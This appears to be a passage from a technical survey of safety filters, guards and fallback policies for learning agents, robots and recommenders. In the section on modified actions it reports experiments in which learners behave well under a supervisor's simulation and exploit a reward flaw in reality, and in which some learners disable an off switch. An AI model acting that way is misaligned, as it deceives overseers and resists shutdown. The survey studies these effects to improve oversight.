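Q(s, a) = the smallest margin that will occur if the agent does a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

If Q(s, a) is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the guard looks for the action with the highest Q. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate Q by reinforcement learning in simulators. The model therefore learned from what happened after each action, without human verdicts on single actions.

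In the main test, a language model steered a moving car using a text description of its surroundings. Pandya and colleagues paired ReGuard with three models of different sizes and compared it with a refuse-only guard, which had learned to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. ReGuard had the highest rate of safe arrivals with all three models. The refuse-only guard had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Its agents arrived no more often than unguarded ones.

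Adding a recovery policy to the refuse-only guard did not substantially improve it. The guard checked only one step ahead, so it often detected danger too late to avoid it. ReGuard jointly learned when to intervene and how to recover, which let it intervene while recovery was still possible.

ReGuard still made serious errors. When it steered by itself, the car arrived safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparable guard with access to exact positions failed in 13.2%. ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover, and flagged only 56% of the proposed actions from which it would fail to recover.

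The second setting was a simulated shop. In one example, the cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each brought seven of eight carts under budget, while three Llama models managed four or five each. Only ReGuard had special training. The test is too small to support much, and it measured how well each model could repair a cart, not how well it could filter another agent's choices.

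In the third setting, the guard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. When the guard intervened only on dangerous intentions, safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. It gave advice at 62.1% of steps. With a driver who obeyed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this setting tested its ability to persuade the driver rather than to find the safe action.

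The method needs a reliable simulator and a fixed definition of failure. It suits collisions and budgets, but a simulator has no obvious way to measure how far a film is from being unsuitable for a particular child.

### Stopping and asking a person

A person who is shown the situation and the proposed action can approve the action, reject it or choose another. This works well for an unsent email, where waiting only delays the message. In one of the driving examples from Pandya and colleagues, a car moving at 10 metres per second is 26 metres from the first obstacle and would reach it in 2.6 seconds. The volunteers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of at least 16 seconds per decision. A system that asks a person therefore also needs a second fallback that it can safely continue until the answer arrives.

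Stopping is not always a safe fallback. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that sudden braking can spill a hot drink, a dropped object can hurt someone, and a robot that freezes mid-movement may lose its balance. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is carrying a mug and is not allowed to enter a restricted area. The robot could put the mug down on a suitable surface within safe reach. Before proposing another action, it then has to check that the area is clear and the mug is stable, and work out what remains of the task.

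The robot also needs a rule for when to call a person. In the benchmark *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a robot should recover alone if a failure has caused no irreversible harm and it can carry out the remedy. It should call a person if damage is continuing, if the state is irreversible, or if it has no reliable remedy.

### When no action is permitted

A strict filter may refuse every available action. Saunders and colleagues prevented this in Road Runner by never blocking the action with the lowest catastrophe score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) rates each action relative to the safest one available, so the safest action stays permitted even at the strictest setting.

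Both methods guarantee that the agent can act, but the least bad action may still be forbidden. Suppose the refusal threshold is 0.1 and the three available actions score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The filter will execute the first, although 0.7 is far above the threshold. This is sensible for a skidding car, which has to do something, but not for a payment assistant that could wait.

Control can also pass to a default policy, as in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022). Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose four steps for a robot with no permitted candidate:

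1. Brake, using a manoeuvre checked in advance for that robot.
2. Reverse to the last state that had a permitted action.
3. Generate a larger and more varied set of candidates over a shorter time span.
4. Ask a human operator to take control.

Zhong and colleagues tell the robot to go through the list until one step succeeds. They describe braking, the first step, as always available, so a robot that followed this literally would never reach step 2. The order makes sense if braking secures the robot and the later steps get it working again. They also want developers to report how often a robot uses each step, because a robot that avoids collisions only by stopping constantly is not useful.

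### Accepting, correcting or taking over

Most safety filters either leave an action alone or intervene fully, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). A filter with a risk score can instead match its response to the risk. The filter in *Topology-Driven Anti-Entanglement Control for Soft Robots* (2026) leaves low-risk movements unchanged, slows down moderately risky ones, and replaces high-risk ones with a cautious movement while the robot replans.

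The master's thesis *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) gives detailed results for such a system. A learned critic estimates the risk of a collision and a separate penalty for getting dangerously close to obstacles. The guard accepts any action that does not move the robot towards the nearest obstacle. If the collision risk is very high and the obstacle is very near, a recovery policy takes over. In other cases, the guard searches for a safer action close to the original if the estimates are high enough or the critic's two networks disagree. The training labels come from distances and collisions in simulation, not from human judgements.

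In 100 simulated episodes of a robot arm reaching past an obstacle, the guard reduced collisions from 70% of episodes to zero. The arm still completed every task, but took 40.3 steps on average instead of 36.3. In a harder task, carrying an object over a wall, collisions fell from 94% of episodes to 13.3%. The arm also completed this task more often, in 95.3% of episodes instead of 90%, partly because it no longer got stuck against the wall. In a large maze, collisions fell only from 65.3% of episodes to 41.3%.

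The small corrections and the takeovers worked best together. With takeovers alone, 108 of the 150 wall episodes had no collisions. Adding corrections raised this to 130 and reduced the number of takeovers per episode from 12.6 to 10.8. Recovery RL, an existing method that switches entirely to a recovery policy, did much worse on this task. At its original threshold, it collided in 6% of episodes but never completed the task. At a more permissive threshold, it completed the task in 92% of episodes but collided in 97.3%.

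Chen and Nan trained each of the robot-arm systems only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If no nearby action lowers the estimated collision risk by a set amount, their guard neither corrects the action nor takes over. It executes the original action, even when it has rated that action as risky.

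## How a reinforcement learner behaves behind the filter

A reinforcement learner improves by trying actions and observing the results. When a filter refuses an action, the learner receives the result of a different action. Unless its designer has built it to take the refusal into account, it treats that result as the outcome of the action it proposed. Such a learner controlling the grid-world robot would try to step into the lava, stay where it is, and be unable to distinguish the refusal from a wall.

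Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, describe this by making the filter part of the environment. Let e(s, a) be the executed action when the agent proposes a. The learner then faces new transition probabilities and new rewards:

P_f(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, e(s, a)) and r_f(s, a) = r(s, e(s, a)).

### Which action gets the credit

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

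Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate. After a refusal, the programmer has to decide whether a in this formula stands for the proposed action or the executed one.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave a building by the stairs or by a ramp. Taking the ramp earns a reward of 6 and ends the episode, so there is no future reward to add. Q(stairs) and Q(ramp) both start at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5. The robot proposes the stairs, but the filter forbids them and substitutes the ramp. If the proposed action gets the credit, Q(stairs) rises to 0 + 0.5 × (6 − 0) = 3 and Q(ramp) stays at 0. If the executed action gets the credit, Q(ramp) rises to 3 and Q(stairs) stays at 0.

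*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists two more options. The program can credit the proposed action but subtract a penalty, or it can make two updates, one for the penalised proposal and one for the executed action. The table shows all four options for the robot, with a penalty of 10. The last column assumes the robot keeps trying both actions.

| Update after a refusal | Stairs / ramp after one refusal | Stairs / ramp in the long run |
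|---|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | 3 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| Credit the executed action | 0 / 3 | 0 / 6 |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty | −2 / 0 | −4 / 6 |
| Do both of the last two | −2 / 3 | −4 / 6 |

Crediting the reward to the proposed action gives the stairs and the ramp the same value, so the robot does not learn to stop proposing the stairs. This is harmless while the filter is on, but if someone removes it, the robot may take the stairs as readily as the ramp.

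Crediting the executed action leaves the estimate for the stairs at its starting value. Here that value was 0, and the robot soon prefers the ramp. But if the robot had trained earlier in a building where stairs were allowed, the estimate might have started at 10. The robot would then propose the stairs every time, and the filter would replace them. Oh and colleagues note that in earlier work on control systems, repeated overrides similarly made a system oscillate or "chatter".

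Which action to credit also depends on the learning algorithm. An off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen, while an on-policy algorithm is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore suggests that crediting the executed action may suit off-policy learning better.

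### Protocol programs and the cost of pruning

The scheme that Abel and colleagues proposed in 2017 has to work with any learner, so it doesn't change the learner's update formula. It adds a component called a protocol program between the agent and the environment. Like an agent, the program receives a state and a reward and returns an action. It can call the real agent, a human or both, and it can alter the actions, states and rewards that pass through it. Altering the rewards gives reward shaping, and altering the states lets the agent train in a simulator until the human declares it ready. A permission filter alters the actions, which Abel and colleagues call action pruning.

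As in the lava grid, the agent stays in the same state after a pruned action and receives a large negative reward. Its observations and rewards don't show whether a person or the environment produced this response.

A pruning rule may remove the action that would have earned the most. Abel and colleagues give a condition under which this never happens. Let Q\*(s, a) be the true total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the human has estimates Q_H(s, a) that are wrong by at most β in every situation and for every action. The program keeps an action only if

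Q_H(s, a) ≥ max_b Q_H(s, b) − 2β.

The optimal action always passes this test. The human underestimates its value by at most β and overestimates any other action's value by at most β, so another action can appear better by at most 2β. Worse actions can pass too, but none that is more than 4β below the optimum. With β = 1, suppose the best action is worth 10 and the human estimates 9, while another is worth 6 and the human estimates 7. The cut-off is 9 − 2 = 7, so the second action just passes, although it is worth 4 less than the best one.

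The proof limits the loss to 4β only for one bad choice followed by optimal ones. The paper applies this limit to the value of the agent's whole policy, but an agent can make such a mistake at every step. The total loss can then reach 4β / (1 − γ), or 400β with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

The condition also concerns only reward, but a filter sometimes should remove the highest-scoring action, as with the thriller on the child's account. In such cases, the learner should be compared with the best policy that respects the prohibition.

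### When the filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues make that comparison for filters that prevent physical failures. They call a filter perfect if it executes only safe actions and never changes a safe one. An action is safe if the agent can still avoid failure forever, whatever happens next. They prove that an algorithm that converges in ordinary environments also converges behind such a filter. A learned policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on. They assume that rewards are bounded, that every episode starts in a safe state, and that neither the filter nor the environment changes over time.

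The theorem also justifies crediting the proposed action. The stairs and the ramp both get a value of 6 because proposing either one leads to the ramp, and 6 is the correct value for each while the filter is on.

A filter trained on human labels is unlikely to be perfect, and it can wrongly block the best permitted action. Its decisions may also change over time, for instance if developers retrain the classifier while the agent is learning, or if the filter refers cases to a person who gets tired.

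The experimental results on learning speed are still encouraging. Abel and colleagues used Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, and counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle exceeded a speed limit. A program enforced the limit in place of a human. After 400,000 actions, an unfiltered agent performed almost as well as a filtered one, but its total reward over that period was around five times worse. In Taxi, where an agent carries a passenger across a grid, they blocked attempts to drop the passenger in the wrong place. This helped Q-learning, and it helped R-MAX, which learns a model of its environment, much more.

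Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a square wall. One of their filters simulates each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop safely. With this filter, the car committed no violations in five runs of each task, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of an unfiltered learner. It also learned substantially faster on the circling task. The filters came from a simulator, not from human labels, so the results do not show how much harm a classifier's mistakes would do. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* warns that frequent or abrupt interventions can destabilise a system that keeps learning while in use.

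### Learners that ignore the filter and learners that avoid it

A learner may also adapt in ways its designers do not want, by seeking out places where the filter interferes less. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which algorithms do this. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a sixth part to the usual five, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that action a is executed in situation s when the agent's policy is π. Without a filter, this is simply π(a | s). For a filter with a fallback, it is

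P_A(a | π, s) = the sum of π(b | s) over all actions b with e(s, b) = a.

In the stairs example, the probability of taking the ramp is the probability of proposing the ramp plus the probability of proposing the stairs. P_A can also depend on the whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) clarifies that the agent chooses an action based only on the state, without seeing how the supervisor will modify that choice, so its adaptation to the supervisor comes from training.

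The first three algorithms that Langlois and Everitt studied all credit the executed action. They differ in how they estimate the reward still to come:

- Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best next action, even one that the filter would refuse. It converges to the policy that would be best with no filter.
- Virtual Sarsa assumes the next action that the policy would choose, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning.
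- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that is really executed. It therefore learns to avoid situations in which later refusals cost reward, but takes no account of a refusal of the action it is choosing now.

Evolution strategies vary the whole policy and keep the versions that receive the most reward, so they can learn both to avoid situations where the filter is likely to intervene and to choose actions that do not trigger it.

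One of the test environments lets the agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In simulation, honest completion earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in that simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. In 10% of cases the agent gets the opposite of what it chose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

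| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 runs. A policy that always chose reality and completed the task honestly would average 1.8. The evolution strategy did better by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw where nobody checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their poor scores, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

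In a second environment, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed it. Ignoring modifications is a disadvantage in a third environment, where the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which a random action replaces the one it chose 90% of the time. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy did not drink it, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did, because an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own ability to act.

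The proof that Q-learning converges requires the environment to execute every action in every situation again and again. A filter that always refuses the stairs prevents this, which is why the robot's estimate for the stairs never changed. If the filter sometimes allows the stairs by mistake, the robot will learn its estimate only from those occasions.

For this reason, an algorithm that ignores the filter would probably not have prevented the Road Runner failure, in which an agent found a way of dying that the classifier did not recognise. Such an algorithm has no incentive to look for gaps in the filter, but once random exploration had produced a death that got through and earned extra points, Q-learning would have learned a higher value for the actions that led to it and kept proposing them.

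### Why independence from the agent is incomplete

A permission function can evaluate an action without information about how the agent learns, but the effect of its refusals depends on the learning algorithm. Behind the same filter, one agent could keep proposing forbidden actions while another learns to disable the filter.

How the filter reports a refusal also matters. Q-learning ignores modifications only if it learns which action was executed. The protocol programs of Abel and colleagues don't provide this information, because the agent sees only its own proposal, an unchanged state and a penalty. Q-learning therefore treats a refusal as an ordinary event in the environment and will try to avoid it like any other loss. Langlois and Everitt show the same effect in the whisky example, where Q-learning learns not to drink if it observes its actions before they are modified. A developer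 who wants a learner to be indifferent to the filter therefore has to change the agent itself so that its update receives the executed action.

The penalty that teaches the robot not to propose the stairs has the similar side effect of favouring any situation with fewer refusals. If the filter refuses actions often in one corridor and seldom in another, the robot has a reason to prefer the second, whether or not it is safer.

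The theory also doesn't cover policy-gradient algorithms, which many practical systems use. This family includes A3C, which controlled the Pong and Road Runner agents. Langlois and Everitt tested its simplest member, REINFORCE, in one small environment and report that it behaves differently from all the other algorithms, but they leave a precise description to later work. Developers therefore have to find out by experiment how policy-gradient agents respond to a filter.

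### The forgetting test

A learner that has stopped proposing forbidden actions may start again. Saunders and colleagues investigated this in Pong after noticing that agents with a penalty but no filter never stopped entering the forbidden zone. They counted how often a filtered agent tried to enter the zone. The filter blocked these attempts, so the count approximates the number of catastrophes the agent would have caused without the filter.

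There were two plausible explanations. The agent's policy was stochastic, drawing each action at random according to the network's probabilities, so it might sometimes pick a bad one by chance. Or the cause might be catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier learning while training on new data. An agent that has learned to stay out of the zone gets little new data showing why it should. To separate the explanations, Saunders and colleagues switched off further learning, the randomness, or both. Without the randomness, the policy was deterministic, meaning that it always took the action with the highest probability.

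| Policy | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | On | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Deterministic | On | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Stochastic | Off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Deterministic | Off | 0 (0) |

The normal agent, in the first row, attempted a catastrophic action about once every 83 episodes. Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate to about one in 13. Switching off learning but keeping the randomness cut the rate to a quarter of the normal agent's, and switching off both brought it to zero. Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting is the main problem. They also found that, after the agent had mastered the game, the probability the network gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten as training went on.

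These swings may explain the surprising result in the second row. Whenever the network briefly ranked the forbidden move first, a deterministic agent would take it every time, while a stochastic agent would still often pick another move. The paper does not test this explanation.

A person can stop supervising the agent long before the filter can be removed. Abel and colleagues point out that in a small grid, the filter can store each catastrophic action the first time the human blocks it, and the human can retire once the list is complete. The filter still has to check the list at every step because, as the Pong result shows, an agent that keeps learning may return to an action it has avoided for thousands of episodes. Removing the filter is more plausible if the developers freeze the policy and make it deterministic, but then the agent can no longer adapt.

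### Taking the filter off

Some roboticists nevertheless want to use a filter only during training, because a walking robot may lack the computing power and accurate measurements needed to run one at every step. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) tried to train policies that would stay safe without a filter after training.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, h(q), which measures how far the robot at position q is from danger. In a simple navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. The filter lets the robot approach at a speed of at most α × h(q), where α is now a constant that sets how cautious the filter is. With α = 2 per second, a robot 0.5 metres from a wall may approach at up to 1 metre per second, and at 0.25 metres it must slow to 0.5 metres per second. If the policy proposes a faster approach, the filter executes the permitted velocity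 closest to the proposed one.

During training, the policy also receives a penalty with two parts. One grows with how far the proposal exceeded the speed limit, and the other with the distance between the proposed and corrected velocities. Yang and colleagues trained policies with the filter, the penalty, both or neither, and tested each in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
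|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained behind the filter with no penalty did worse when the filter was removed than a policy trained without a filter. It had probably learned that steering towards an obstacle was harmless, since the filter always corrected the movement. A good safety record behind a filter is therefore very weak evidence of how the agent will behave without it.

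With the penalty, removing the filter did far less damage. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy has internalised the constraint, but the table supports a weaker claim, because removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. That rate might be acceptable for a robot that bumps into things but not for one that can injure people. Most of the remaining safety also seems to come from the penalty, since a policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well. The filter mainly helped by preventing collisions during training. It may also have made the policy more robust. When the researchers added random disturbances to the movement and ran the policies without a filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded in 91.7% of layouts, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

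Policies trained with both then controlled a real humanoid robot with no filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the method failed to climb. The paper gives no failure rate for these demonstrations.

The method would be harder to use with human permission labels. Its penalty depends on how far a proposal is from a permitted one, and a program would have to use the classifier's score for that distance, as with projection. The policy would then learn the classifier's errors along with the prohibition, and there would be no filter left to correct later.

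More recent work tends to keep the filter and train the agent to work well with it. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn a competitive game behind the same filter they will use after training. The paper describes using the same filter as critical. The policies learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) adapts a trained humanoid policy to a filter already in use, giving the policy a compact description of the filter's constraints as an extra input. That should reduce unnecessary refusals when the constraints are correct. If the filter is a learned classifier, the same input could also make it easier for the policy to find actions that the filter wrongly permits.

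A developer who still hopes to remove a filter can first leave it on and count the actions it blocks, as Saunders and colleagues did. A long run with none is useful evidence. If an agent proposes no forbidden actions in n independent episodes, the 95% upper limit on its rate of forbidden proposals is about 3/n per episode, so showing that the rate is no more than one in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 episodes without a forbidden proposal. However, the count includes only the forbidden actions that the filter detects, and it can't be used to predict the agent's behaviour once learning resumes.

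## How a recommendation agent behaves behind the filter

In the contextual bandit model, a filter causes fewer complications for a recommender than for a reinforcement learner. The recommender's choice has no effect on the next context, so it cannot learn to steer towards situations with fewer refusals. Assigning credit is also simple. If the filter replaces a thriller with a cartoon, the viewer's rating is credited to the cartoon. However, the model ignores how real viewers change with what they watch, so it misses any harm that builds up over many recommendations.

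Balakrishnan and colleagues designed Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, a bandit algorithm that respects prohibitions it has learned from examples. It adds the learned prohibitions to the agent's own scores instead of using a separate filter, so the agent's choices differ from those a filter would allow.

### Teaching a bandit what is allowed

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing between options whose rewards are uncertain. The program keeps a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. An option's range starts wide and narrows as results come in, so an option the program has seldom tried sometimes gets a high draw and is tried again.

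In the contextual version, the context is a list of numbers c, and each action k has an unknown list of weights μ_k. The expected reward is μ_k · c, the sum of the products of matching entries. From the occasions on which it chose action k and received reward r, the program computes

B_k = I + the sum of ccᵀ, g_k = the sum of rc, and the estimate m_k = B_k⁻¹ g_k,

where I is the identity matrix. It then draws weights from a normal distribution with mean m_k and covariance v²B_k⁻¹, where v sets how much it explores. If the context is always the single number 1 and an action has earned a total of 3 in four tries, then B_k = 5, g_k = 3 and the estimate is 0.6, with a variance of v²/5.

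The teaching phase repeats these steps N times:

1. The agent sees a context.
2. It chooses an action.
3. A teacher answers 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it is not.
4. The agent updates its estimate of what is allowed, using the formulas above with the teacher's answer as the reward.

The teacher then leaves, and the recommendation phase begins:

1. The agent sees a context.
2. For each action, it draws one set of weights for reward and another for permission. Multiplying each by the context gives a predicted reward R_k and a permission score A_k.
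3. It chooses the action with the highest value of σR_k + (1 − σ)A_k.
4. It observes the reward and updates only its reward estimates.

The designer sets the weight σ between 0 and 1. At σ = 0 the agent follows only what the teacher taught it, and at σ = 1 it follows only the reward. The paper uses a teacher's signal of 1 to mean "allowed" in the teaching phase and "violates" when it counts errors. Here 1 always means allowed, and a behavioural error is a forbidden action the agent took.

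### The film and warfarin tests

For the first test, Balakrishnan and colleagues took the 1,000 most-rated films and the 100 most active users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and filled in missing ratings with predictions. They randomly assigned each user to one of seven age bands and set which of ten genres each band could see. A film was forbidden to a band if any of its genres was. The teaching phase used 200 films that did not appear in the recommendation phase.

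The agent received a film as its context and, as its action, picked one of the 100 users to recommend it to. This makes the prohibitions easy to follow, because a horror film that is off limits to a 12-year-old can go to an adult. On a child's account, by contrast, the user is fixed, so the agent has to find a different film.

The table shows results after 100,000 teaching queries, averaged over five runs of 50,000 recommendations. Regret is how far, on average, the reward fell short of the best available. The first row shows an agent that knows the true rules and removes every forbidden choice, which makes it a perfect permission filter. The agent chose its queries at random in one version of the teaching phase and used Thompson sampling in the other.

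| Agent | Regret, random queries | Errors, random queries | Errors, Thompson queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 0.229 | 0 | 0 |
| Blend, σ = 0 | 0.277 | 0 | 489 |
| Blend, σ = 0.25 | 0.222 | 0 | 542 |
| Blend, σ = 0.5 | 0.193 | 212 | 734 |
| Blend, σ = 0.75 | 0.181 | 2,417 | 2,413 |
| Blend, σ = 1 | About 0.18 | 27,654 | 22,900 |

After random teaching, the blend at σ = 0.25 made no errors and had slightly less regret than the perfect filter. Balakrishnan and colleagues highlight this result, but the difference in regret is probably noise. The perfect filter doesn't use the teaching queries, yet its regret ranged from 0.215 to 0.229 across runs with different numbers of queries. It is more certain that the blend at σ = 0 had more regret than the filter, because that gap was clear. Unlike a filtered agent, an agent at σ = 0 ignores reward even when choosing between permitted actions.

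Raising σ from 0.75 to 1 added almost no reward and produced about eleven times as many errors. A designer could not discover this during use, because the agent gets no feedback on permission in the recommendation phase. The researchers could count errors only because they had written the rules. Anyone else would have to set σ by testing the agent on judgements that were not used to teach it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues were surprised that their agent learned the prohibitions better from random queries than from Thompson sampling. A likely reason is that Thompson sampling treats "allowed" as a reward, so it soon chooses mostly allowed actions and the teacher has few chances to say no. The Pong overseers also had few chances to say no once their agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone.

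The algorithm needed many answers to learn such simple rules. With random queries, errors at σ = 0 fell from 177 after 5,000 answers to zero after 100,000. At 0.8 seconds per judgement, the speed of the Pong overseers, 100,000 answers would take about 22 hours. The rules consisted of 70 yes-or-no entries, and a parent could fill in the ten entries for one child's age band in a minute. The test shows that the algorithm can recover a simple rule from examples, but many real prohibitions do not follow genre.

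The second test used patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose is hard to get right. The context had 39 features, such as age and other drugs taken, and the actions were a low, medium or high dose. The researchers gave some patients two invented features at random and added a "no dose" action. If a patient had both features, the agent was supposed to prescribe nothing, but it earned reward only for the dose in the records, so obeying the prohibition always meant giving up reward.

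After 50,000 teaching examples, the blend at σ = 0.25 had about the same regret as the perfect filter but made about 1,500 errors in 20,000 decisions, or 75 per 1,000. This error rate is hard to interpret because the prohibition applies only to patients with both features, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. If a quarter of the patients had both, the agent would have wrongly prescribed for 30% of those patients. The same weight gave no errors with films, but it was far from safe here, where reward and permission conflicted.

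The paper also proves two bounds on regret, one relative to the best reward-seeking policy and one relative to the best possible blend, but neither limits how many forbidden actions the agent takes.

### Why the blend is not a filter

Suppose a recommender has three films to choose from. A high permission score means that the film is probably allowed.

| Film | Predicted reward | Permission score | Blend at σ = 0.8 | Filter with threshold 0.5 |
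|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 (chosen) | Removed |
| B | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Chosen |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.64 | Permitted |

The blend recommends film A, although the learned constraint rates it as probably forbidden. The filter removes film A before comparing rewards, so it cannot recommend the film however high its reward.

Dividing the blended score by σ gives R + ((1 − σ)/σ)A, so the agent in effect maximises reward with a penalty for low permission scores. At σ = 0.8, one unit of permission counts as much as 0.25 units of reward. Film A's permission score is 0.65 lower than film B's, which lowers its total by 0.1625, but its reward is 0.2 higher, so it still scores higher overall. A large enough reward can outweigh this penalty, like any other, although the agent learns it from a teacher and not by committing violations.

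The right value of σ depends on which films are available. With these three films, the blend picks film B instead of film A if σ is below about 0.76. If the only alternative to film A had a reward of 0.2 and a permission score of 0.95, σ would have to be below about 0.48. A setting that has worked for months can therefore fail when the permitted films have low rewards. If every film is forbidden, the blend still recommends one, while a filter can return an empty list.

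The blend is better for preferences that come in degrees, such as those of a parent who would like less violence but would accept an exceptional film with some. It also handles uncertain scores better, because a small error in the score changes the total only slightly, whereas a filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes opposite decisions at 0.49 and 0.51. A filter is the right choice for films the child must not see. The two can also be combined, with a filter removing the clearly forbidden films and a blend ranking the rest.

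*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes both the bandit and a threshold-based alternative, in which the agent has two rankings of possible decisions, one for preferences and one for ethical priorities. If the two rankings are close enough, the agent follows its preferences. Otherwise, it goes down its preference ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise. This is closer to a filter, but the first check compares whole rankings, which could be close overall and still disagree sharply about the decision at hand.

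Thompson sampling can also work with a true filter. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling (2017)* gives the example of choosing a route to work when some roads are closed. The only change is that the agent picks the route with the shortest sampled travel time from the open routes. It learns travel times as before and never has to weigh a road's closure against its speed.

If the permission rule must be learned during use, the agent can estimate it alongside the reward. The algorithm in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints (2019)* randomly samples a model that predicts both, then keeps only actions whose safety measure is at least (1 − α) times that of a baseline policy. If the baseline scores 0.8 and α is 0.1, an action must score at least 0.72. Because the sampled model varies, the same action can be permitted in one round and refused in the next.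 The algorithm also needs to observe the safety measure after each choice. In the film test, the teacher was absent and could not provide this feedback.

### Filtering a ranked list

A large recommender chooses from many items. X's "For You" feed, for example, starts with about 1,700 candidate posts for each request, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the feed through the code that X published in 2025. Ranking models predict how the user will react to each post. The software then combines the predictions into a score, orders the posts and mixes in advertisements.

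Checking so many candidates individually for each user can be too slow. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that KuaiMod, a moderation model at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, makes 6.81 judgements per second on a cluster of 48 graphics processors. At that speed, 1,700 judgements would take more than four minutes. A platform can instead judge each video once and store the label. The stored label doesn't account for the situation, but a simple rule can, for example by refusing any video labelled "violent" on a child's account.

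The filter can run before or after the ranking. If it runs first, the software doesn't have to score posts that the filter would refuse. If it runs afterwards, a slow classifier has to check only the posts near the top. For example, if 60% of posts fail, the software has to check about 50 to fill 20 places. As with a single choice, the result is the same either way, provided that the filter gives the same verdicts, each post's score does not depend on the other posts, and the software replaces refused posts with others from further down the ranking. If the software cuts the list to 20 before filtering, the user may get only eight posts.

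Before scoring posts, X's 2025 code uses fixed rules to remove any that are older than 48 hours, duplicated or already seen. After scoring, four filters can remove posts that Grok, X's language model, has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence.

Filtering early does not help if the recommender has gathered the wrong candidates. If a filter for a child's account permits 1% of 1,700 posts chosen to suit an adult, only 17 remain, and they may be the dullest. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about reordering a feed, and lets the user's requests influence which items the system retrieves. Strict filters can also leave nothing to recommend. In the paper's film catalogue, most combinations of genre and decade filters would have produced an empty feed.

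A false-permit rate that is acceptable for single posts can be too high for a list, because each added post is another chance for an error. Suppose 5% of the candidate posts are forbidden, and the filter permits 15.4% of those and refuses 1.9% of the allowed ones. About 0.8% of the posts that pass are then forbidden. If the errors are independent, roughly 15% of 20-post lists contain at least one forbidden post.

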